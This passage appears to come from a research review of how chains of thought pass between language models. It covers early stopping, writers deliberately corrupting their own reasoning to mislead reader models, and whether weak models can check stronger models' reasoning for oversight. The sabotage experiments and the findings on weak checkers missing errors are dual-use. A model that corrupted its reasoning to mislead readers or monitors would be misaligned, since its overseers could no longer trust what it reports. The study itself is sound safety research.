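If part of a chain is enough, the writer could stop early and save computation, but it would have to decide when to stop without knowing the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues tried using agreement among the readers to decide. Their one-step rule stops at the first prefix where all the readers in a group give the same answer. Their two-step rule stops only when all the readers give that same answer at two prefixes in a row. If the readers never agree, the rule uses their answer from the full chain.

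They simulated both rules on the finished chains. These are the results for forced answers on AIME, with accuracy relative to the writer's own:

| Readers | Rule | Agreements after the stated answer | Change in accuracy | Share of the chain used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One-step | 42.3% | −27.0 points | 51% |
| 2 | Two-step | 82.1% | −5.7 points | 74% |
| 3 | One-step | 58.8% | −16.5 points | 63% |
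| 3 | Two-step | 89.1% | −0.8 points | 79% |
| 4 | One-step | 66.9% | −11.9 points | 68% |
| 4 | Two-step | 91.7% | +1.5 points | 82% |

Requiring agreement on a second prefix helps more than adding readers, since two readers that agree twice lose less accuracy than four that agree once. This is probably because each reader's guess changes as more text arrives, so accidental agreement rarely lasts, whereas a stated answer remains in every later prefix. The gain in the last row is little more than one problem out of 90 and could easily be noise.

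On AIME, readers that could continue the reasoning let the writer stop sooner under both rules. They lost much less accuracy than forced readers under the one-step rule, but under the two-step rule, groups of three or four lost slightly more. Groups of four, for example, used 74% of the chain and lost 0.7 points. The share of the chain used doesn't include the reasoning these readers wrote themselves. If each of four readers has to finish the problem at every prefix, that extra reasoning could easily cancel out the saving on the writer.

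Repeated answers from a single model are a much worse signal. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) stopped a model once its answer had stayed the same over several consecutive sentences. Accuracy rose slightly on simple factual questions, but on AIME 2024 the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 56.7% to 13.3%.

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, tested a similar rule that stops when a model gives the same answer at three consecutive steps. Over five models and five benchmarks, the answer at that point was wrong 64% of the time on average. In 55% of those mistakes, the model would have reached the right answer if it had continued. Stopping early could save a lot of reasoning, since between 41% and 52% of it came after the model had first reached its final answer. But a model can also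 repeat a wrong answer for several steps while it is still working. The two-step rule may do better partly because a tenth of a chain is much longer than a sentence or a step, so an answer has to stay the same for longer to pass.

### What the readers' agreement is evidence of

With forced answers on AIME, agreement among four readers is usually much weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be. When the agreement lasted for two prefixes, the correct answer was already in the text 91.7% of the time. If four models repeat a number they all read there, their agreement shows that the number was easy to find, but it adds almost no evidence that the number is correct beyond the writer model's having stated it.

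The accuracy figures also suggest that the readers weren't checking the writer's work. The writers averaged 77% on AIME, and the strictest rule raised that by 1.5 points, so it still gave a wrong answer to about a fifth of the problems. The readers never agreed on some of those, but if they had been checking, agreement should have raised accuracy much more. Cheng and colleagues warn that several readers may agree on the same wrong answer. Their method can't show how often a wrong answer stated in the text causes this, because they located only correct answers.

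Agreement before the answer appears may not be better evidence than later agreement, even though it can't come from copying the answer. The one-step rule, which picks up far more of these early agreements, was much less accurate. Readers forced to answer without the information they need may fall back on the same guess. Models often share wrong answers even when they haven't read the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than the one time in three expected by chance, and that this was more common among accurate models.

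A model's agreement with itself is no more reliable as a sign that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

Agreement among readers would be most useful if they could not solve the problem alone, saw no stated answer, and still reached the same result from the same prefix. They would share any mistake in that prefix, but each would have worked through the remaining steps separately. Cheng and colleagues report how often such readers succeeded individually, but not how often they agreed or how often their shared answer was right.

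## Wrong and deliberately corrupted reasoning passed between models

Cheng and colleagues searched each text only for the correct answer, so their results don't show how reader models respond to a wrong one. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this more directly. They passed reasoning from four writer models to seven reader models, then asked the writers to sabotage their own reasoning and tested the readers again.

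Of the four writers, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B are general-purpose models, while Phi-4-reasoning and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 were trained specifically for reasoning. The seven readers ranged from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.1 70B. The questions came from two sets of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, and two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge (science, four options) and CommonsenseQA (five options). Each writer produced one text per question, and every reader received it, which makes 28 writer-reader pairs per benchmark.

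### Three measures

- **Verifiability** is the share of all questions on which the reader, given the writer's text, gives the writer's answer, right or wrong.
- **Correctability** covers only questions that the reader gets wrong alone. It is the share of these that the reader gets right with the writer's text.
- **Deceptiveness** covers only questions that the reader gets right alone. It is the share of these that the reader gets wrong after reading a corrupted text.

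To compare the four writers on the same questions, Aggarwal and colleagues calculated the last two measures using only the questions that all four had answered correctly. On GSM8K this left 833 of 1,319. Gemma 2 2B answered only 40 of the 833 correctly on its own, so its Deceptiveness is a share of those 40 and its Correctability is a share of the other 793.

These are the averages over the 28 pairs:

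| Measure | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 96.6% | 96.0% | 81.9% | 80.5% |
| Correctability | 73.2% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| Deceptiveness | 49.2% | 40.4% | 27.9% | 29.9% |

Even the 70B reader got only 36% of the GSM8K questions right on its own, which suggests that readers had to answer without writing out any working. Readers could therefore probably have avoided many of the mistakes that a text "repaired" if they had been allowed to write out the arithmetic themselves.

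Each writer model corrupted its own reasoning, following an instruction to add a "subtle but fatal error", such as multiplying where it should add, while keeping the length and tone. Because each writer edited its own text, an unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain a change in the reader's answer.

### The answer in the last line

Aggarwal and colleagues prompted writers to end their original reasoning with a line such as "The final answer is ####7". They state that readers received the text "unchanged" and describe no step that removes this line. They then prompted readers to answer in the same "####" format. A reader could therefore get full marks for Verifiability by repeating the end of the text. The instructions for corrupted texts, however, forbade a final answer.

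Readers do rely heavily on such lines. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, took worked solutions to GSM8K problems and varied the steps and the last line separately. Qwen 2.5 3B gave the correct answer this often:

| | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

The model's score fell 5 points when the steps were corrupted but the last line was right, and 60 points when only the last line was corrupted. Garcia also tested two models that closely match readers in the other study. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer, Mistral 7B gave that answer 98% of the time, Phi-4 30%, and Qwen 2.5 32B 1%. Larger models may therefore be better at detecting the contradiction. The rates depend on the wording, since Qwen 2.5 7B followed the wrong line 59% of the time in one version and always in another with a more strongly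 worded ending.

Aggarwal and colleagues' figures are also inconsistent. Falcon3 10B got 688 of the 833 GSM8K questions wrong on its own, and the writers' texts repaired 49% of these. That leaves about 350 questions on which the writer was right and Falcon3 was still wrong after reading its text. These alone are 27% of the benchmark, so Falcon3's Verifiability can't be higher than 73%, but the reported figure is 97%. The figures for four other readers conflict in the same way.

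As described, both measures use the same text and prompt, so something in the procedure must have differed. The texts for Correctability may have lacked the last line, or the two measures may have used different rules for extracting the reader's answer. If the last line was missing, 49% is a better estimate than 97% of how often Falcon3 could get the answer from the steps.

### Agreement on wrong answers

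Aggarwal and colleagues count a repeated mistake as the best evidence of transfer, since it is unlikely to happen by chance. They infer that a text can transmit the conclusion of flawed as well as sound reasoning.

They don't report Verifiability separately for wrong answers, but their other figures imply a minimum for GSM8K. All four writers were right on 833 of the 1,319 questions, so at least one was wrong on each of the other 486. The writers therefore gave at least 486 wrong answers out of 5,276, or 9.2%. Readers disagreed with writers on only 3.4% of questions. Even if all of those disagreements were on wrong answers, readers must have repeated at least this share of the writers' mistakes:

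(9.2 − 3.4) / 9.2 = 63%

The same calculation gives at least 34% on SVAMP. It gives no minimum on the multiple-choice sets because readers disagreed with writers too often. The GSM8K minimum also depends on the Verifiability figures, which may be too high given the conflict with Correctability.

If 63% is roughly right, chance can't explain it, because the answers are numbers rather than a few options. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that were both wrong on a four-option question chose the same option about 60% of the time, even without any shared text. But numerical answers can differ in far more ways, so shared mistakes probably explain only a small part of the 63%.

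Copying could explain all of these results, since a wrong answer in the last line is as easy to repeat as a right one. The wrong answers are therefore good evidence that readers used the text, but they can't show that readers used the reasoning. Testing the conclusion about flawed reasoning requires a text that leaves out the wrong answer.

Such a test also needs a no-reasoning baseline for the same questions. The published baseline covers only questions that every writer got right, so it doesn't measure how often a reader would make the writer's mistake without seeing the reasoning. A fairly simple fix is to delete the stated answer from the writer's reasoning on questions it got wrong, then compare how often the reader gives that wrong answer with and without the remaining text.

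### Benefit and the reader

The main finding is that the benefit of a text depended mostly on which model read it, while the harm from a corrupted text depended mostly on which model wrote it.

On GSM8K, Correctability ranged from 49% for Falcon3 10B to 99% for Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The four writers' averages were all between 67% and 73%. Aggarwal and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking of readers by how much they benefited was similar across writers (0.67), but the ranking of writers by how much they helped showed little agreement across readers (0.13).

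The asymmetry on ARC-Challenge depends largely on one reader. Correctability varied by 50 points among readers and 17 among writers, but without the top reader, Gemma 3 12B, the readers' range falls to 24 points. Gemma 3 12B had answered only 50 of 757 questions (7%) correctly alone, when random guessing would give 25%. It was probably giving its answers in the wrong format, and the writer's text may have shown it the right one. The lowest score is also uncertain, because Llama 3.1 70B had only 31 mistakes to correct.

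Mistral 7B is a different kind of exception, with a Verifiability of 97% on GSM8K but 42% on ARC-Challenge and 33% on CommonsenseQA, where no other reader fell below 77%. On its own, Mistral correctly answered 498 CommonsenseQA questions that all the writers also got right. Those are already 41% of the benchmark, so it would have done better by ignoring the text. A failure to understand the reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a problem with the answer format seems more likely.

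This model also accounts for about half of the difference between arithmetic and multiple choice. Without it, average Verifiability is about 89% on ARC-Challenge and 88% on CommonsenseQA. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the rest arises because a calculation leads to one value while several multiple-choice options can seem plausible, or because readers already have their own answers to those questions. They acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

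### Harm and the writer

Corrupted texts from Phi-4-reasoning made readers lose 77% of their correct GSM8K answers, compared with 15% for texts from DeepSeek-R1. The readers' average losses varied less, from 27% to 63%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored low largely because it often refused to corrupt its reasoning and returned a correct version instead, so its 15% mostly measures how often it followed the instruction. The two general-purpose writers differed by 8 points on GSM8K and by at most 12 on any benchmark, in every case less than the difference between readers. The claim that harm depends mostly on the writer therefore rests on the two reasoning models, one of which often didn't do the task.

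Phi-4-reasoning's high score is also hard to interpret because some corrupted texts weren't really reasoning. Two people and a language model checked 1,000 of them for coherence, passing any text that was a recognisable attempt at the question. The three judges agreed on 925 texts and rejected 227 of those (24.5%) as unreadable, unrelated or gibberish. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that an incoherent text could mislead a reader simply by confusing it. If a quarter of the GSM8K texts were incoherent and always made the reader lose its answer, they would account for about half of the 49.2% Deceptiveness. The paper doesn't break the rejected texts down by writer, so they could be concentrated in Phi-4-reasoning's output.

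Deceptiveness also counts any wrong answer, whether or not it follows from the error. Suppose a problem requires adding 5 and 2, and the corrupted text multiplies them. Readers that answer 10 and readers that answer 3 both count as deceived, although only the first group followed the text. Some of the accuracy loss may also come from a missing last line. When Garcia replaced only that line with a neutral sentence, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 61% to 27%, although Phi-3-mini's rose from 34% to 90%. Giving readers the original reasoning without its answer would show how much of the loss comes from the error.

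Despite these problems, Deceptiveness is in one way a better test than Verifiability of whether readers use reasoning, since readers of the corrupted texts should have had no final answer to copy. It would be better still if each text implied a known wrong answer, because an experimenter could then count how often readers give that answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used GPT-5 to make small edits, such as adding a negation, so that a model's reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it.

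*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changed one step of a model's reasoning, removed the text after it and had the same model continue. Some continuations bypassed the error, some corrected it, and some carried it through to a wrong answer. Those that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the inserted words, which suggests that the model had adopted the error rather than simply become confused.

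A reader that keeps its correct answer may not have noticed the error either. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini inserted errors into the reasoning of eleven frontier models. In about a fifth of trials the answer didn't change, even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. Phi-4 was the reader most resistant to errors on all four benchmarks, but it also answered the most GSM8K questions correctly alone, so it may have relied on its own answer more than on any check of the text. The larger Llama 3.1 70B lost more of its correct answers than Phi-4 on every benchmark, so size alone didn't protect a reader.

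### Newly written questions as a check on memorisation

All four benchmarks are older than the models, so the models' training data may have included the questions and answers. Aggarwal and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash write 250 new questions in the style of each benchmark, using 10 to 15 of the original questions as examples. For the arithmetic sets, they used South Asian names and settings, which are less common in English training data.

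The results hardly changed. Verifiability was 97.3% on the new GSM8K-style questions and 83.1% on the CommonsenseQA-style ones. Deceptiveness was 50.1% on the GSM8K-style questions. Mistral 7B again did badly on multiple choice. The reasoning written by Phi-4-reasoning was again the most harmful, and that written by DeepSeek-R1 the least.

This makes it unlikely that the findings depend on models having memorised particular test questions. The original baseline was already good evidence against that for GSM8K. On its own, Falcon3 10B answered only 17% of the retained questions correctly, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. The baseline is useful because *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports strong signs that a smaller Falcon3 model had seen GSM8K in training.

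Testing on new questions doesn't rule out copying, however. A reader that repeats the last line will agree with the writer whether the question is old or new, so copying would also produce the stable Verifiability that Aggarwal and colleagues found.

They also can't rule out familiarity with the type of question, since a word problem with new names may need the same steps as one in the training data. The new questions may also be easier, which could hide a drop in accuracy when models can't rely on memorisation. On its own, Llama 3.1 70B answered every new SVAMP-style question correctly, compared with 206 of the 227 it faced from the original set. Aggarwal and colleagues say they didn't match the difficulty of the two sets and treat the new questions only as a check on trends.

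Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran a more careful control for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to the original. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder. Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on it, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

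Even on well-matched questions, a drop in score can have several causes. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists memorisation, imperfect matching, and the model having learned the benchmark's surface conventions, and argues that scores alone can't distinguish them. For testing reasoning passed between models, Zhang and colleagues' problems would be most useful if the writer's answer were deleted and the reader's score when working alone were the baseline. Memorised answers and copied last lines could then explain very little of any recovery gain.

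## Weak models as a measure of how readable reasoning is

Aggarwal and colleagues gave readers complete texts from four writers, and the texts helped about equally whichever writer produced them. But a complete text usually states its answer, which can hide differences in the reasoning before it. Roytburg and colleagues looked for such differences by giving two weak readers longer and longer prefixes of texts from twelve writers. They call the property they measure "weak-to-strong legibility".

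Open models ranging from Qwen3-4B to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking generated 84,396 chains of thought on three benchmarks: MATH (5,000 competition problems), GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions with four options) and LSAT (1,598 multiple-choice logic questions from law-school admission tests). The chains were given to two weak models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Without these chains of thought, the weak models answered 20% to 27% of the questions correctly on each benchmark.

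### Two measures of transfer

The experimenters give the reader the problem and the first three sentences of the writer's chain, placed as the start of the reader's own reply. As in other continued-reasoning tests, the reader can continue from there, in this case for up to 1,024 tokens. If it still hasn't given an answer, the experimenters prompt it for one. They repeat this with the first six sentences, then nine, and so on up to the whole chain.

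Roytburg and colleagues convert each prefix to a percentage of its chain and sort the results into 50 bins, each 2% wide. They count only chains that reached the correct answer. Let μ(x) be the share of the readers' answers that are correct when they have seen x% of the chain. First-order transfer utility, or transfer for short, is the average over the bins:

transfer = (1/50) × Σ μ(x)

Second-order transfer utility, or spread, describes when readers first succeed. Let h(x) be the share of chains for which the first correct answer falls in bin x, leaving out chains on which the reader never succeeds. Spread is the entropy of this distribution divided by its largest possible value:

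spread = −(1 / log 50) × Σ h(x) log h(x)

It is 0% if every first success falls in the same bin and 100% if they are equally common in all bins.

Suppose there are five bins and five problems. One writer always states the answer in its opening sentences, and the reader copies it. The reader is right in every bin, so transfer is 100%, but its first successes all fall in the first bin, so spread is 0%. With another writer, the reader first succeeds in a different bin on each problem and stays correct afterwards. Its accuracy rises from 20% to 100% in equal steps, so transfer is 60% and spread is 100%.

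Spread compares chains with one another, so it can't show whether a single chain helps the reader gradually. Roytburg and colleagues interpret high spread as a sign that a chain releases its information evenly, but the example shows why that doesn't follow. In each of the other writer's chains, the reader jumped from wrong to right at a single point, and only the position of the jump varied.

Spread also correlates at −0.91 with chain length, probably in part because the prefixes grow by three sentences at a time. A reader that can solve a problem without the chain will usually succeed at the first prefix. Three sentences are 10% of a 30-sentence chain and 6% of a 50-sentence chain, so these successes fall in different bins when chains are short, but all fall in the first bin when chains have 150 sentences or more. Short chains can therefore score well without being more even, and transfer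 is the more useful measure.

### Accuracy and transfer

These figures are averages over the three benchmarks. The fifth column leaves out prefixes in which a detector found the answer already stated.

| Writer | Accuracy | Tokens per chain | Transfer | Transfer without stated answers | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1,462 | 43.0% | 38.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2,141 | 43.6% | 39.1% | 76.2% |
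| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 4,312 | 61.2% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4,767 | 56.9% | 52.6% | 68.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 3,099 | 43.3% | 42.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 3,747 | 47.8% | 45.7% | 68.4% |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 960 | 41.8% | 40.7% | 85.6% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 5,716 | 60.3% | 57.9% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 3,372 | 48.0% | 45.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 696 | 44.0% | 41.9% | 90.0% |
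| QwQ-32B | 51% | 3,783 | 52.5% | 50.1% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 686 | 45.1% | 43.6% | 89.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B is the most accurate writer but comes eleventh in transfer. Scores near the bottom are close, though, and it is only about 2 points behind Gemma-3-12B in seventh place.

Roytburg and colleagues overstate the pattern when they report in their abstract that the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks third in accuracy and first in transfer, and DeepSeek-R1 ranks fourth in accuracy and third in transfer. The description fits the two GPT-OSS models, but not accurate models in general.

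The overall correlation between accuracy and transfer is −0.39, where −1 would mean opposite rankings. It pools 36 combinations of writer and benchmark, so differences between the benchmarks contribute to it. The writers average 83% accuracy and 45% transfer on MATH, but 50% accuracy and 55% transfer on GPQA, where readers can guess among four options. Within each benchmark, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on LSAT. With twelve writers, it would have to be near −0.6 to be statistically significant at the usual level.

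Roytburg and colleagues give a narrow confidence interval for the pooled figure, from −0.42 to −0.36. They computed it by resampling chains from the same twelve models, so it doesn't show how the figure would change with other models.

A length limit may also have contributed. Each writer had at most 8,192 tokens for its reasoning and answer, and a model that ran out of tokens got no credit. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA and answered only 29% of the questions correctly. The limit probably lowers the accuracy of the writers with the longest chains, and those writers also tend to have the highest transfer.

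### Checks for length, stated answers and choice of reader

Longer chains have higher transfer, with a correlation of 0.68 overall and 0.83 on both MATH and GPQA. To control for length, Roytburg and colleagues predicted each writer's transfer from its average chain length and ranked the writers by how far they exceeded the prediction. The new ranking's correlation with the original was 0.73 on the pooled benchmarks and 0.80 on LSAT, but only 0.41 on MATH and 0.44 on GPQA, so length seems to explain much of the original ranking on MATH and GPQA.

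Cutting chains by percentage favours long ones. On MATH, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 581 tokens and Kimi-K2-Thinking 2,164, so a quarter of a typical Kimi chain contains almost as much text as a complete GPT-OSS chain. Roytburg and colleagues also cut the GPQA chains by percentage of tokens instead of sentences and got a similar ranking, but this still gives readers more text from longer chains. A fairer comparison would give readers the first 500 tokens of every chain. GPT-OSS-120B might then do much better, because its chains would often be nearly complete. Its low transfer may therefore be due more to the shortness of its chains than to missing steps.

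Answers stated in the chain matter less for most writers. In the median correct chain, the answer first appeared about 87% to 89% of the way through, and in 10% to 16% of correct chains it appeared before the halfway point. When Roytburg and colleagues dropped every prefix that already contained the answer, the new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.87 on MATH, 0.61 on GPQA and 0.92 on LSAT.

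Kimi-K2-Thinking is the main exception. Without stated answers, it falls from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. Its high transfer seems to come partly from stating the answer early and then continuing to check it. DeepSeek-R1 stays in the top three on every benchmark, so it is the better example of a model with both high accuracy and high transfer.

The detectors missed between 14% and 29% of the answer statements in hand-labelled samples, so some copying probably remains. Dropping prefixes also changes the mix of problems, because the later bins keep only chains that took a long time to reach an answer. These problems are probably harder, which may partly explain Kimi's fall.

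The ranking of writers depended little on the choice of reader. Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B gave similar rankings, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.96, and the ranking from a third reader, OLMo-3-7B, mostly matched theirs. Much stronger readers also gave roughly the same ranking. However, with Qwen2.5-14B as the reader, writers built on Qwen models rose by an average of two places on MATH.

### Stable rankings and inflated levels

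A stable ranking of writers doesn't show how much of the readers' success came from the text. If readers could solve 20% of the problems without it, every writer's score would rise by about the same amount and the order wouldn't change.

Transfer is inflated in this way because Roytburg and colleagues leave out the empty prefix and don't subtract a no-reasoning baseline. Average transfer over all writers and benchmarks is 49%, or 45% without stated answers. The two readers averaged 22% alone, so the gain without stated answers is about 23 points. The real gain is probably somewhat smaller, since the readers alone would do better on the problems the writers solved than on the full set.

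A much more accurate reader can still rank the writers in a broadly similar order. Qwen3-4B, this time acting as a reader, was tested on 151 MATH problems with its own reasoning switched on. Without a prefix, it scored 64 points higher than the two small readers did on average. If they solved about 21% of these problems, as on MATH overall, it solved about 85%. Its accuracy with the writers' prefixes ranged from 83% to 98%, so the least helpful writer apparently gave it no benefit. Its ranking of the writers had a correlation of 0.74 with Phi-3-Mini's.

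### Keeping only problems that every writer solved

Roytburg and colleagues report measuring transfer only on problems that all twelve writers solved. This makes the comparison fair, since every writer faces the same problems and the readers have the same baseline for each writer. But only 1,761 of the 7,046 problems meet this condition, because no benchmark can contribute more problems than its weakest writer solved. On GPQA, OpenReasoning-32B answered only 29% of the 448 questions correctly, so at most about 130 can remain.

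This selection removes mostly hard problems, where a weak reader most needs help and where people overseeing a strong model would most want to follow its reasoning. A writer that explains routine algebra well may skip steps on a problem near the limit of its ability, and the selection would hide that.

The appendix describes a looser rule that keeps every chain whose writer answered correctly. The published counts fit this rule better, because they include 49,991 correct chains for MATH alone. The stricter rule would allow at most 21,132 across all three benchmarks (1,761 problems times twelve writers).

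The looser rule keeps more hard problems but makes the comparison less fair. GPQA transfer would be measured on about 130 questions for OpenReasoning-32B and about 310 for GPT-OSS-120B. If the less accurate model solved mainly easy questions, readers would do better on its questions whatever the text contained. That alone could produce a negative correlation between accuracy and transfer.

Both rules also exclude the writer's wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues tested wrong chains separately, but they counted how often readers reached the correct answer, not how often they repeated the writer's mistake. Readers' accuracy was 33 points lower than with correct chains, and the writers ranked in a similar order, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.81. Roytburg and colleagues attribute the drop to misleading content, but harder problems could also explain it, since the writers got these problems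 wrong.

### Spotting wrong reasoning

If transfer measures something useful for oversight, weak models should also find it easier to check the reasoning of high-transfer writers. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by showing a weak model a problem with a complete chain and asking whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the wrong chains were natural failures on problems that most writers got wrong. Others had been correct until Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error that led to a wrong answer.

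They scored the checker with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged chains that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong chains that it flags). They then compared these scores with the writers' transfer. The per-writer results cover eleven writers and omit OpenReasoning-32B, which ranks second in transfer. The table shows the results for Phi-3-Mini, including its balanced accuracy, for which guessing would give 50%:

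| Wrong chains | Balanced accuracy | Correlation of F1 with transfer | Correlation after allowing for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, inserted errors | 86.5% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| MATH, natural errors | 79.3% | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| LSAT, inserted errors | 64.6% | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| LSAT, natural errors | 83.0% | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| GPQA, inserted errors | 56.9% | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| GPQA, natural errors | 54.2% | −0.71 | −0.44 |

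On MATH, the correlation is strong for Phi-3-Mini, which flagged 81% of DeepSeek-R1's natural errors but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Some of that gap may come from differences in which problems the models got wrong, since a model that rarely fails may fail mainly where mistakes are hard to see. The correlation also holds for inserted errors, which avoid this confound.

The support from other checkers is weaker. With OLMo-3-7B, the correlation on MATH was 0.84 for inserted errors but only 0.14 for natural ones. With Llama-3.2-1B, it was −0.61 for inserted errors, but this model did worse than guessing, so its results are weak evidence about any writer.

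On LSAT, higher transfer was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more detected errors. For inserted errors, transfer had a correlation of 0.82 with precision and −0.32 with recall. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they would not make it safer to rely on the checker to catch mistakes.

The result for natural LSAT errors almost disappears after allowing for length, and the token limit may explain why. Kimi-K2-Thinking's LSAT chains averaged 5,784 tokens, so some of its failures were probably chains cut off at the limit. A checker can detect a missing answer even if it can't follow the argument. Phi-3-Mini's F1 was 0.97 on Kimi's natural errors and 0.13 on those of Gemma-3-12B, whose chains averaged 708 tokens.

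The GPQA results show no sign of a benefit. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that checking graduate-level science requires facts that small models don't know and can't work out from the chain. That is plausible, but Phi-3-Mini scored close to chance on these questions, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit. A checker that knows more science might give a different result.

Even the MATH result is only a correlation across eleven writers. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that training a model for higher transfer might not make its errors easier to spot.

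### Closed models show only summaries

Roytburg and colleagues tested no closed models, because the companies that run them release only summaries of the reasoning. This was still true of leading models in late 2026. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide that covers Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and a different model writes the summary. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and offers summaries on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models.

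Giving a reader the summary instead of the original chain of thought would test a different text. A summariser can leave out steps that a weak reader needs, or state the main idea more clearly than the original did. Either change could alter the writer's rank.

The open models are easier to study. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full chain of thought from its GPT-OSS models, a feature that OpenAI's hosted models lack. But results for the open models may not carry over to stronger models with different training.

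Outsiders can't get around the restriction by passing the hidden reasoning to a weaker model without reading it. Developers can return a hosted model's encrypted reasoning to OpenAI in a later request, but the company removes it if they switch to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family. OpenAI describes this as a safeguard against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It also means that only OpenAI can run this test on its own strongest models.

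## Finishing another model's half-done solution

The weak readers that Roytburg and colleagues used could already solve about a fifth of the problems alone, so their scores don't show whether a text can help a reader solve problems it otherwise couldn't. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested this by giving models the start of a stronger model's solution to problems that those models could almost never solve alone. *Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cut solutions at three points and compared how well readers from the writer's model family and readers from another family finished them. Readers in both experiments often failed, and the scores alone don't explain why.

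### Three reasons for failure

In a problem from the 2024 AIME contest, Aya walks 9 kilometres every morning and spends t minutes in a coffee shop. The outing takes 4 hours if she walks at s kilometres per hour, and 2 hours and 24 minutes if she walks at s + 2. The task is to find how long it takes at s + ½. The solver sets up two equations and finds that s is 2.5, then that t is 24, and then that the answer is 204 minutes.

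A reader given half of this solution may fail because the text lacks a step the reader can't supply, such as setting up the equations. The text may include s = 2.5, but the reader may be unable to calculate t, the next step. Or the reader may be able to calculate t but not follow the text, because another model's way of writing is unfamiliar to it.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, found a clear case of a step that was too hard. They had a small Qwen model finish its own solution to Aya's problem many times from different points. Its chance of success rose only a little once the text contained s, and much more once it contained t. The model had written the text itself, so unfamiliar wording can't explain this.

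Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, plotted a model's accuracy on five hard problems as they revealed more of a correct solution to each. Accuracy stayed near zero until the revealed text included a key idea, then jumped.

### Recovering from a distraction

Li and Goyal tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding. Their first test, "recoverability", measures whether a model can recover from a distraction, not whether it can recover the writer's answer. A model that ignores the inserted text gets full marks.

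Li and Goyal take a question that the model can solve, cut off the model's reasoning at a chosen point, and add the words "Wait. Let me think", followed by the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different question. The model then continues from there. If it follows the inserted reasoning, it solves the wrong problem.

On 200 mathematics questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. Models that were better at mathematics didn't reliably recover more often. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest benchmark scores but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

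Distractions reduced recovery most when they came at the beginning. R1-Qwen-32B recovered 21% of the time when the distraction came first and 90.5% when it came after 60% of the model's own reasoning. Li and Goyal suspect that models need to restate the question before they start, and keeping the opening paragraph raised R1-Qwen-32B's recovery rate from 21% to 74.5%. But scores also changed at later positions, where the opening paragraph should already have been in the text. AM-Thinking-32B gained 34 points at the 60% position, and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 29.5 points at the 80% position. Li and Goyal's explanation is therefore tentative, because something else in the set-up probably changed too.

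Li and Goyal also repeated the test with distractions written by five other models. Fourteen of the 15 scores changed by less than 5 points, so it hardly mattered whether a model had written the distracting text itself.

### Help on problems beyond the reader's ability

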